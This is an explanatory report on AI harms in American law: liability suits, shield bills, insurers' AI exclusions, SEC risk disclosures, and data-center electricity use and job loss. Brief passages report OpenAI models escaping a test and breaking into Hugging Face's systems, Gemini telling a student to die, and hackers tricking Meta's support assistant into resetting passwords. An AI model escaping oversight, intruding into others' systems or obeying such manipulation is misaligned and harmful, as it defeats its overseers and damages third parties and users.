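Four hypothetical plaintiffs sue over harm from AI in American courts under ordinary rules. A family lost a 17-year-old son who had talked to a chatbot about suicide for months. A customer service worker earning $45,000 a year lost a job to a chatbot. A person living near a data center has had worse asthma since its gas turbines started, and pays $300 a year more for electricity. A small manufacturer lost $2 million in sales and $100,000 in ruined equipment after criminals used an AI model to break into its network.

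| Claimant | Recognized injury | Duty or defect | Causation | Most likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Yes, a death | Arguable, if the chatbot's design was defective | Disputed | The chatbot's developer |
| Worker | No, only lost wages | No, the chatbot worked as designed | Clear | Nobody, unless the dismissal was unlawful |
| Neighbor | Yes for asthma, no for the bill | Yes, if the pollution was unreasonable | Needs medical evidence | The data center's operator |
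| Manufacturer | Yes for the equipment, doubtful for lost sales | Doubtful | Weakened by the criminals' choices | The criminals, or its own insurer |

A worker dismissed because of a chatbot has the clearest evidence of causation, since the employer may have announced the reason. But the worker also has the weakest legal claim, because American employers can generally dismiss people for economic reasons. Labor law sometimes requires notice or consultation, and those duties fall on the employer.

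The neighbor's claim doesn't depend on AI. A landowner can sue over fumes or noise that substantially and unreasonably interfere with the use of a home, and the result would be the same if the data center only streamed films. The neighbor shares the loss from a higher bill with every other customer, and utility regulators deal with it. Insurance lawyers may still call all of this AI risk. Wall (2026), in *The Intelligence is Artificial. The Catastrophic Risks Are Real*, counts neighbors' complaints about bills, water, noise and property values among the risks an insurer should track. He cites a study that found local opposition had blocked or delayed $64.4 billion of data center projects in under a year. On those figures, opponents have had more effect by blocking or delaying projects than they are likely to have by suing for damages afterward.

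The manufacturer can sue the criminals if they are found. To win a case against the model's developer, it would have to show that the safeguards were unreasonably weak, that the developer owed a duty to a stranger, and that the criminals would have failed with other tools. Even then, many courts would treat the $2 million in lost sales as pure economic loss and refuse to compensate it, or would award only the part that resulted from the ruined equipment.

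OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, in a hack that lasted several days according to a letter to OpenAI from 15 attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Hugging Face has a much stronger case for negligence than someone harmed by a criminal's misuse of a model, because no criminal was involved and OpenAI chose how to run the test. Hugging Face would still have to prove losses of a kind that courts compensate.

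### Bills that would shield developers

Legislators can block claims that would otherwise succeed. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published its safety protocol and transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill was still before the legislature in April 2026.

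Such a threshold has an odd effect. Suppose that a developer is careless but not reckless, that its model helps someone to make a weapon, and that the law values each death at $5 million. If the weapon kills 99 people and injures nobody else, the developer could owe:

99 × $5 million = $495 million

Under the bill, a developer would owe nothing if its ordinary carelessness led an AI system to kill 100 people. Supporters can argue that a clear rule encourages companies to publish safety plans and protects them from ruin. But the bill would remove the threat of damages where the harm is greatest, and a published plan may still be inadequate.

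U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided that the developers publish certain information about those models. It covers individual mistakes more than catastrophes. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley instead proposed a federal law that year that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

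### How insurers exclude AI

Someone who wins a lawsuit can collect only what the defendant can pay, and many businesses rely on insurance to pay judgments. An American company's general liability policy covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Verisk, a company that drafts standard insurance forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for all three kinds of claim if they arise out of generative AI. A narrower one removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to policies that cover a company's products and finished work. The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images, audio, video or code.

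The exclusions define risk by technology and don't mention severity or probability. A company whose policy included the broadest clause would have no cover if its website chatbot gave a customer fatal medical advice or libeled a local plumber. Harm caused by an agent built on a language model would be excluded too, whether the agent deleted a file or escaped control. The hiring tool would probably fall outside the definition if it only ranked applicants, though general liability policies seldom cover discrimination in hiring anyway. Layoffs were never covered, and most policies already exclude pollution. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for other kinds of policy, such as those that cover directors. It refers to any use, deployment or development of AI.

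An insurer may exclude a risk only because it can't set a price, not because it expects large losses. EconoFact, a website on which economists explain policy, points out that records of past harm are a weak guide because the technology changes fast and nobody collects the data in a standard way. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. It proposes that NIST run a database of AI incidents, modeled on the confidential reporting system for aviation, to provide the missing data. That would help insurers price common harms, such as bad advice from chatbots, but not disasters that have never happened.

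Some start-ups, by contrast, offer special AI coverage or help insurers price it, according to an article published by LawAI, a legal research institute. The article's author, who works for one of these start-ups, asks whether such insurers will spread good safety practices or merely help their customers avoid liability.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed that the US government make insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters. The government already does this for terrorism. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress set up a program that requires certain insurers to offer terrorism coverage and has the government pay most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016, the Treasury has also used a "data call" to describe a hypothetical attack in detail and ask insurers what it would cost them.

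In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury tells insurers the coordinates of the crash and how long the cloud service takes to recover, and they estimate their losses and the share the government would pay. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses totaled more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and the program costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

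Carpenter and colleagues want similar scenarios for AI, such as a bioweapon or the collapse of financial systems. They respond to three objections they expect. Insurers might do this work voluntarily, but a comparable private exercise by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, involved 57 firms in 2023, against an estimated 700 or more in the Treasury's program in 2017. An AI disaster might spread around the world and be far larger than an attack on one city, but insurers already have to estimate the cost of epidemics and cyberattacks that AI didn't cause. People might also panic, but Carpenter and colleagues think underwriters' discipline would make the least plausible stories less prominent.

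Their last answer is the weakest, because a data call of this kind asks what an event would cost and not how probable it is. A price needs both. Suppose insurers agree that an AI-assisted attack on the power grid would cost them $50 billion. The expected annual loss, which is the starting point for a premium, depends on a number that the exercise does not supply:

$50 billion × 1/1,000 = $50 million a year

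$50 billion × 1/100 = $500 million a year

The exclusions also complicate the estimates. Insurers have terrorism losses to estimate because the law requires them to offer that coverage. An insurer that has excluded generative AI from its policies could truthfully answer that a catastrophic AI failure would cost it very little. The Treasury would have to ask for total damage, insured or not, or Congress would have to require coverage first. Either way, lost wages would be left out unless someone had insured them. Still, even a rough estimate of severity would give legislators a better basis for thresholds such as California's $1 billion, and the scenarios could reveal weaknesses to fix now.

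Trout (2024) proposed requiring developers of large models to join a federal program that would cover their liability for disasters and charge them according to the risk they create. Trout prefers this to having the government back private insurers, because the government could then influence developers' incentives directly. The charge would matter most for damage beyond a developer's assets, where the threat of a lawsuit no longer makes the company more careful. Trout acknowledges that the program could not pay out after a catastrophe that also destroyed the government.

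## AI risk in company filings to investors

A company that sells shares to the American public has to tell investors about any AI risk that is material to them. Most large companies now do, but they mainly describe risks to themselves. Researchers compared these warnings with 1,901 incidents in which AI had harmed someone, and found that in half of the incidents the company had never warned investors about that type of harm.

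### What a company has to disclose

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to describe their material risks in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual report, Form 10-K. Companies update this section in quarterly reports and announce certain important events between reports on Form 8-K. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how probable it is and how much it would matter to the company as a whole. Guide 51 similarly combines probability and severity, but under the materiality test only the effect on the company matters.

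The telephone company that replaced 40,000 workers with a chatbot is an example. The workers lost $1.8 billion a year in wages, which investors would see as a saving. Their risk is that the layoffs might provoke a strike or drive customers away. Suppose that a strike would cost $300 million, that its probability is 10 percent and that the company earns $10 billion a year:

10% × $300 million = $30 million, or 0.3% of a year's profit

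The company's lawyers could reasonably leave this risk out, even though 40,000 people had lost their jobs.

Managers and their lawyers first decide whether a risk must be disclosed. The SEC can challenge their decision, and investors can sue over it. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, count 583 SEC enforcement actions for all types of violations in the 2024 fiscal year, with $8.2 billion in financial penalties and repayments. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue for a pure omission under the main antifraud rule, even if SEC rules required the information, though the SEC can still act. Companies take a greater legal risk when they present a danger as hypothetical after it has already happened. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had done this with the misuse of users' data.

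### More warnings, few details

The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 12 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, listed AI as a material risk in 2023. The share was 58 percent in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and 72 percent in reports available by mid-August 2025. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* reports a share of 83 percent by the end of 2025. The count uses a broad definition of AI that includes robotics and automation.

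In 2025, 38 percent of the companies mentioned damage to their reputation, and 20 percent mentioned cybersecurity. They also cited changing regulation, copyright disputes and AI projects that fail to deliver the promised results. None of the categories in The Conference Board's summary concerns layoffs or electricity use.

British reports show a similar rise. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025, but only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports contained a warning classed as substantive. Only seven of all the reports disclosed actual harm.

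AI developers write more about the dangers of the technology itself. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. Anthropic warned that people could use AI to build deadly weapons, and that autonomous systems could cause harm "independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the filing also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company does not need a reliable probability to list a risk, so Anthropic could tell investors about a danger that Judge Gonzalez Rogers would not let Russell describe to a jury.

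Anthropic still tied these dangers to its business, writing, for instance, that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents, regulation and a damaged reputation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who worries about extinction, argues that the company played the danger down by mentioning it only briefly and treating most alignment problems as routine. Filings can also treat data centers as a risk to the business. Before Anthropic's filing was public, Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that it would list public hostility to AI and data centers as a key risk factor. In that case, the risk to investors comes from the opposition, whether or not the data centers harm their neighbors.

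### Matching 1,901 incidents with company filings

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how much of the harm caused by AI appears in companies' filings to investors. They collected 9,001 incidents, dated January 2016 to September 2026, from three public databases: the AI Incident Database, a similar collection called AIAAIC, and a monitor of news reports run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They then gathered 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved.

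A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident and each passage about AI in the risk factors to one of the MIT repository's 24 types of risk. Even a single item in a list, such as "cybersecurity", counted as disclosing that type of risk. The model's labels agreed closely with a person's on samples of 100 incidents (Cohen's kappa of 0.92) and 100 passages (0.89). A smaller Claude model also coded samples, but the comparison with a person is the better check because both models come from the same developer and may share errors.

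The researchers then asked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next regular report. They could answer both questions for 1,901 incidents:

- In 845 cases (44.5 percent), the company disclosed the type of risk both before and after.
- In 99 cases (5.2 percent), it did so only afterward.
- In seven cases (0.4 percent), it had disclosed the type of risk before but then dropped it.
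- In 950 cases (50 percent), it never disclosed it.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a graduate student who wanted help with homework to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had listed "harmful content" among the risks of AI in its January 2024 annual report, so the researchers counted this type of risk as disclosed. Alphabet's next annual report added the violation of people's publicity rights but did not mention the student.

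In the second incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet had written that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", but it named no risk of the relevant type before or after the incident. A threatening chatbot can drive away a company's users and lead to lawsuits, whereas Turkish readers who lose a source of news have no obvious claim against Google.

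The same difference appears throughout the collection. In the table, "never disclosed" means the company did not name that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular report.

| Type of incident | Share never disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures (errors, false statements, security flaws) | 33% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 30–42% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 42% |
| Discrimination | 55–64% |
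| Inequality and worse employment | 55–64% |
| Concentration of power | 95% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 97% |
| Damage to the shared information environment | 100% |

Companies disclosed the types of risk behind 67 percent of system failures, but those behind only 2 percent of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms (the last three rows). Even when companies disclosed a type of risk, they often presented themselves as the victim. In 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents that involved the safety and failures of AI systems, the company named only itself as harmed in the relevant passages.

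The share of incidents whose type the company never disclosed was one half overall, but it fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. After the release of ChatGPT, companies began to mention many types of risk at about the same time, seldom in response to an incident of their own. The exception is social system harms, for which the undisclosed share stayed high, at 99 percent before 2024 and 96 percent since.

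### The four harms in the filings

Misuse is the best covered of the four harms, at least for cyberattacks. Only one of the companies had disclosed AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons as a risk by the end of 2022, but 45 percent had by the third quarter of 2026. Companies face such attacks themselves. Fraud appears less often, perhaps because the victims of a deepfake ad bear the loss and American law largely shields the platform that ran the ad from liability.

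The closest figures for job loss are those for the MIT category of inequality and worse employment. In 55 to 64 percent of these incidents, the company never disclosed this type of risk. Companies had not disclosed it beforehand in 68 cases, and did so afterward in 14 of them. The remaining 54 imply roughly 84 to 98 employment incidents in the sample, so the percentages are based on few cases. Microsoft was the first to disclose this type of risk, warning in 2018 that it could suffer "brand or reputational harm" if its AI became controversial because of its effect on employment. This counts as disclosing harm to workers, although the stated damage is to Microsoft. Under the coding rules for Form 8-K, which companies use to announce events, a staff cut counts if AI takes over the work, but slower hiring is treated as an ordinary business matter.

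Allmendinger and colleagues give no percentage for environmental harm and no separate figure for loss of control when they discuss their results. They found only 32 incidents that harmed something other than people and organizations, such as animals or ecosystems, and they want future researchers to use finer categories that separate environmental damage. Incident databases would seldom include ordinary electricity use anyway.

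### How far the result can be trusted

Companies that list more risks will match more incidents by chance. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within the same year, 1,000 times. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand in 54 percent of system failures and 29 percent of social system harms. They actually disclosed it in 62 percent of system failures and 1 percent of social system harms. The gap between the two was nearly as wide among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, so differences between companies such as Tesla and Facebook don't explain it.

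The researchers also repeated the match with broader categories. Even with the MIT repository's seven domains instead of its 24 types, companies never disclosed the risk in 42 percent of incidents. The figure was 26 percent if a warning about any harm from AI counted. The finding about social system harms depends more on the choice of categories. The share never disclosed drops from 98 percent to 58 percent with seven domains and to 33 percent if any AI harm counts. On that loosest test, the share for system failures is 20 percent. Companies still neglect social harms, but the 2 percent disclosure rate partly reflects how finely the scheme divides them. The narrow categories are easier to defend here, because investors learn little about the loss of independent news from a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers.

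However, the generous matching makes companies look more forthcoming than they are. Two models rechecked 94 of the disclosed incidents against the matching passages. Each classified 89 passages as describing the harm that occurred, but close to half of these were general sentences about the company's AI as a whole.

The sample has limits that recoding cannot fix. The databases rely on news reports, which cover large, English-speaking companies more heavily. OpenAI is missing because private companies do not file annual reports with the SEC, although it is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The most important limit is that the researchers saw what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. An undisclosed incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have hidden a real financial risk. Only hiding a real risk would be a problem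 under the securities laws, and the study does not accuse any company of breaking them.

### Financial and double materiality

Under *financial materiality*, the American standard, a company discloses only what matters to investors. *Impact materiality* requires it to disclose serious harm to other people or the environment, even if the harm never costs the company anything. *Double materiality* applies both tests.

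The best argument for financial materiality is that investors need a short, relevant document, and that other laws can address harms that deserve attention. A company that discriminates will face lawsuits and fines, and the risk will then be material. SEC Chair Paul Atkins thinks companies already disclose too much. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) quotes his complaint that they "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency" to protect themselves from lawsuits. Recent data from one study give the argument for financial materiality some support. Among incidents of discrimination or toxic content that affected groups or society, the share never disclosed fell from 85 percent before 2024 to 3 percent since. New rules in Europe and the United States took effect in the same period, though the study cannot separate their influence from that of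 ChatGPT's release.

Supporters of double materiality answer that some harms never affect the company that causes them. Polluted information or concentrated power affects everybody a little, so no single victim has much of a claim, and the company has no market incentive to disclose the harm. Company filings almost never mention harms to social systems, which is strong evidence for this view, but it doesn't show that requiring disclosure would reduce those harms.

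Allmendinger and colleagues also suggest a way to reach such harms without changing the definition: authorities could fine companies for them. Suppose that a company with $100 billion in annual revenue settles a complaint about its chatbot for $5 million. The EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for AI practices that the AI Act prohibits:

$5 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.005% of revenue

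7% × $100 billion = $7 billion

Nearly all investors would care about the fine, and few about the settlement. But authorities can fine a company only for something the law forbids, so lawful layoffs and electricity purchases would still matter to investors mainly as costs and savings.

### The rules in late 2026

The SEC has declined to write disclosure rules specifically for AI and is trying to shorten its general ones. In January 2026, Chair Atkins asked for proposals that would limit required disclosure to material information (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). Officials have since suggested replacing long, defensive lists of risks with a standard list of baseline risks (JD Supra, *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*, 2026). This could remove many of the vague sentences about AI from annual reports, with little loss to investors. In May the SEC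 proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly (CHRO Association, 2026). On November 13 it proposed changes to executive pay disclosure, but existing requirements remain in effect for now (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026).

The agency still enforces those requirements. Its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, and for fraudsters who use AI to deceive people on social media. PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing*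 (2026) connects the scrutiny to worries about spending on AI infrastructure and circular financing, in which companies fund their own customers. The risk to investors in a data center is that it never earns back its cost.

The EU adopted double materiality in its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022. In December 2025 EU legislators agreed to limit the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, but they kept double materiality. The reporting standards cover ten topics, including climate change, workers and consumers, but none is specifically about AI. A large company could therefore have to report the emissions of its data centers and the effects of mass layoffs without calling either an AI risk. The AI Act does not give the public the missing information, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents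 only to the authorities.

### Does disclosure change what companies do?

The best evidence that disclosure can change how companies behave comes from mining. Hans Christensen and colleagues, whom Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that injuries at American mines fell after the owners had to include safety records in their financial reports. AI companies also narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between different groups of people after an independent audit published those rates. In both cases, outsiders could compare specific numbers.

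Risk factors about AI contain few such numbers, and companies rarely revise them substantively after something goes wrong. In 845 incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk both before and after. Companies left the passage unchanged in 378 of these cases, and in another 368 they made only edits that added nothing about that type of risk. They reported the incident itself in 33 of all 1,901 cases. In April 2026 hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords and took over Instagram accounts. In its next quarterly report, Meta changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" in a warning about vulnerabilities from AI, but did not mention the accounts.

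When companies did fix a problem, the pressure came from something other than their filings to investors. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Managers might also give a risk more attention once it appears in their company's filings, but the study did not measure that.

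Companies' warnings about cybersecurity once helped predict which of them would suffer a breach. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include these warnings whether or not they were especially exposed, and the link weakened. If the same happens with AI, every company could list it as a risk without helping investors identify the dangerous ones.

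## Electricity use and job loss outside the AI risk rules

Most AI risk rules leave out electricity use and job loss, but other laws apply to both. Utility regulators, planning boards and air-quality agencies oversee data centers, and labor law covers dismissals. Data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, and AI accounted for perhaps a third of that. Several authorities regulate parts of this use, but none has complete figures. The evidence of job loss is strongest for young people in occupations such as software development. American labor law gives them very little protection, because an employer can stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

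### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes some of the most widely used figures. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. These totals include email, video streaming and online banking. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses the IEA's data to separate out the facilities that specialize in AI, which consumed 155 TWh in 2025, or 0.5 percent of the world's electricity. The same data show them reaching 465 TWh in 2030, out of a total of 945 TWh. AI would then account for about two-thirds of the growth:

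(465 − 155) ÷ (945 − 485) ≈ 67%

Forecasts for later years are higher and less certain. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects that all data centers will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7 percent of world demand.

Even the figures for past years are estimates. S&P Global's total for 2025 is 788 TWh, about 60 percent above the IEA's. Our World in Data attributes almost two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. AI's share is even harder to establish. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) explains that AI tasks are increasingly hard to distinguish from other computing, and that there is little data on how much energy each kind of work uses. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) cites an IEA estimate that counts only accelerated servers, the machines with specialized chips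 that do most AI work. That estimate puts AI's share at about 15 percent rather than a third.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. It projects 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. The model multiplies the number of servers that companies buy by the power each one draws, and its weak point is the assumption about how heavily the servers are used. In the main forecast, servers that answer users' requests run at 20 percent of capacity in 2030 and draw 20 percent of their rated power when idle. If both figures are 30 percent, the total rises to 782 TWh. The extra 133 TWh is more than two-thirds of what American data centers used in 2024, and it depends on facts that the companies running the servers could look up.

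AI's energy use per task has been falling by a factor of ten or more each year, according to the IEA, but people are also giving AI much bigger tasks. A typical chatbot question takes about 0.3 watt-hours, while a request to an AI agent that reasons through several steps takes about 50 watt-hours.

Data centers use a small share of the world's electricity, but more than 20 percent of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's. The IEA projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2 percent of the emissions from the world's power sector.

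### Who pays for the power

In most of the United States, state utility commissions approve household electricity rates, and so decide how to divide the cost of new power plants and lines among customers. Three recent studies reach different conclusions about whether data centers raise household bills.

Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, describes a study of four American grids by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University. They estimated that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by nearly 20 percent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17 percent around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale prices make up 30 to 50 percent of a household bill. If suppliers passed on a 20 percent increase in full, the bill would rise by:

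20% × 30% = 6%, up to 20% × 50% = 10%

The other two studies found much smaller effects. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, linked 385 data centers to 42 utilities and estimated what prices would have been without the capacity added between 2020 and 2025. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the additions raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4 percent of the increase over the period. That is $1.70 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Industrial customers paid $5.40 more per megawatt-hour, or 15 percent of their price increase. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), a research group at Rutgers University, compared bills across utility territories and found no statistically significant effect.

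These results conflict less than they seem to, because Feng and You examined wholesale prices and found the largest increases in a few crowded places, while the other researchers averaged retail prices over whole territories. Regulators also take years to pass new costs on to households, so a small effect up to 2025 does not rule out a larger one later. The IEA points out that a large, steady customer can also lower prices where a system has spare capacity, by spreading fixed costs over more sales. None of the three studies separates AI from other computing.

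The division of costs is a clearer problem. Feng and You calculated that data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38 percent, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. That leaves about $5.1 billion for other customers, with lower-income and rural households hit hardest. A commission could change this by charging data centers more, but the Center on Global Energy Policy's *How AI Growth Can Hyper Scale Energy Equity and Affordability* argues that opaque rate-setting makes it hard to tell whether households are paying more than their fair share. In March 2026 the White House announced a pledge by technology companies to cover their own costs. Ari Peskoe, an electricity law specialist at Harvard, says the pledge "does not change the math", according to the Salata Institute's *The data center boom is colliding with the grid's hardest problems* (2026).

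### Air permits, planning votes and moratoriums

Air pollution law covers the exhaust from a data center's generators. The best-known dispute is over xAI's site in southwest Memphis, where the company trains its Grok models. xAI began running gas turbines there in 2024 without air permits, and the local health department treated them as temporary equipment that did not need permits. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organization NAACP, gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act. It had counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs. In July the county granted xAI a permit for 15. xAI also set up turbines in nearby Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center, and the NAACP sued over those in April 2026.

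The Clean Air Act covered the turbines in Memphis, so their neighbors did not need electricity use to be classified as an AI risk. The Act limits what a turbine may emit and lets citizens sue when a regulator does not act. But enforcement came late, as the turbines had been running for about a year when the county issued its permit.

Local voters and planning boards have more power to stop a project before it starts. On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Arshad. The votes took place in ten states, and voters' concerns included electricity costs and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). Some of the measures were bans or moratoriums (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). A survey that summer by the University of Pennsylvania's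 Annenberg center found that 61 percent of American adults opposed new data centers in their area.

A local vote protects one town but may do little about total electricity use, because the developer can build somewhere else. The economists Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber conclude that policies that steer where data centers are built would hardly change their combined environmental footprint, which depends on how much companies build. They also find that data centers are not systematically located in poorer or less white communities, so southwest Memphis, a largely Black area with many poor residents, is not typical in that respect. Darbro, writing in a University of Chicago publication, reports that the United States had about 3,000 operating data centers in January 2026 and another 1,300 in various stages of construction. Of the planned ones, 67 percent are in rural areas.

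In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building new AI data centers until Congress adopts safeguards, including protections for workers. The moratorium would address total electricity use. The bill is one of the few proposals that link electricity and jobs, since it would use the halt in construction as leverage to get rules on AI.

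Solving one of these problems can make another worse. Developers who can't wait for a grid connection, or whose state requires them to bring their own power, often build gas plants next to their data centers. This may spare other customers the cost of new lines, but BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) estimates that building and running all the on-site gas plants announced in the United States would raise emissions by the equivalent of 10 percent of the American power sector's 2025 total. According to Skinner's *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*, grid operators can ask the Energy Department in an emergency for authority to make data centers switch to backup generators. Most of these generators burn diesel, so using them to prevent blackouts would worsen air pollution nearby.

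### What the energy authorities lack

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures how much electricity data centers use. In March 2026 it started three voluntary pilot surveys and identified 196 companies to ask (EIA, 2026). Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted a mandatory survey. In a letter published by Warren's office, they noted that a 1974 law already lets the agency demand such data from major energy users. In April the agency said it planned to make a survey mandatory, according to *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), from Warren's office.

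The formal proposal followed on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data center with at least one megawatt of computing capacity, about 1,400 in all, once a year from 2027. The notice does not state whether answering would be compulsory. The agency puts the total cost to respondents at $1,158,268, which is small for facilities of this size:

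$1,158,268 ÷ 1,400 ≈ $827 a year for each data center

The agency would publish only aggregate results. A utility commission could compare them with developers' forecasts for a region, but could not use them to check a single company's claims. The notice does not list the survey questions, so it is unclear whether the results will separate AI from other computing.

In the EU, the AI Act itself requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption (Article 53 and Annex XI). A provider that doesn't know the consumption may estimate it from the computing power used. It must give the documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but does not have to publish it. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The preamble to the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named environmental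 protection among the interests behind the Code. The final Code includes a form for the documentation, which covers the energy used in training but, for inference (running the finished model), only the amount of computation on a benchmark.

The emphasis on training misses most of the consumption. Our World in Data cites an estimate that training Grok 4, a large model, took 0.31 TWh. This is 0.2 percent of what AI data centers used worldwide in 2025, and inference probably accounts for most of the total. A provider could therefore complete the form correctly, and the AI Office still could not work out how much electricity the model uses in a year.

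A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires operators of data centers above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use each year to a European database. Because the directive covers buildings and the AI Act covers models, an official trying to find out how much electricity a model uses in Europe would have to know which buildings it runs in and how much of their capacity it uses. Neither law requires anyone to report that. The United States has no general requirement that developers document a model's energy use.

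### How much job loss there is

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, found that American employers attributed 54,836 of the 1,206,374 job cuts they announced in 2025, or about 4.5 percent, to AI. This figure is unreliable and could be too high or too low. Some executives may blame AI for cuts that have more to do with falling sales, because investors like to hear about automation, while others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

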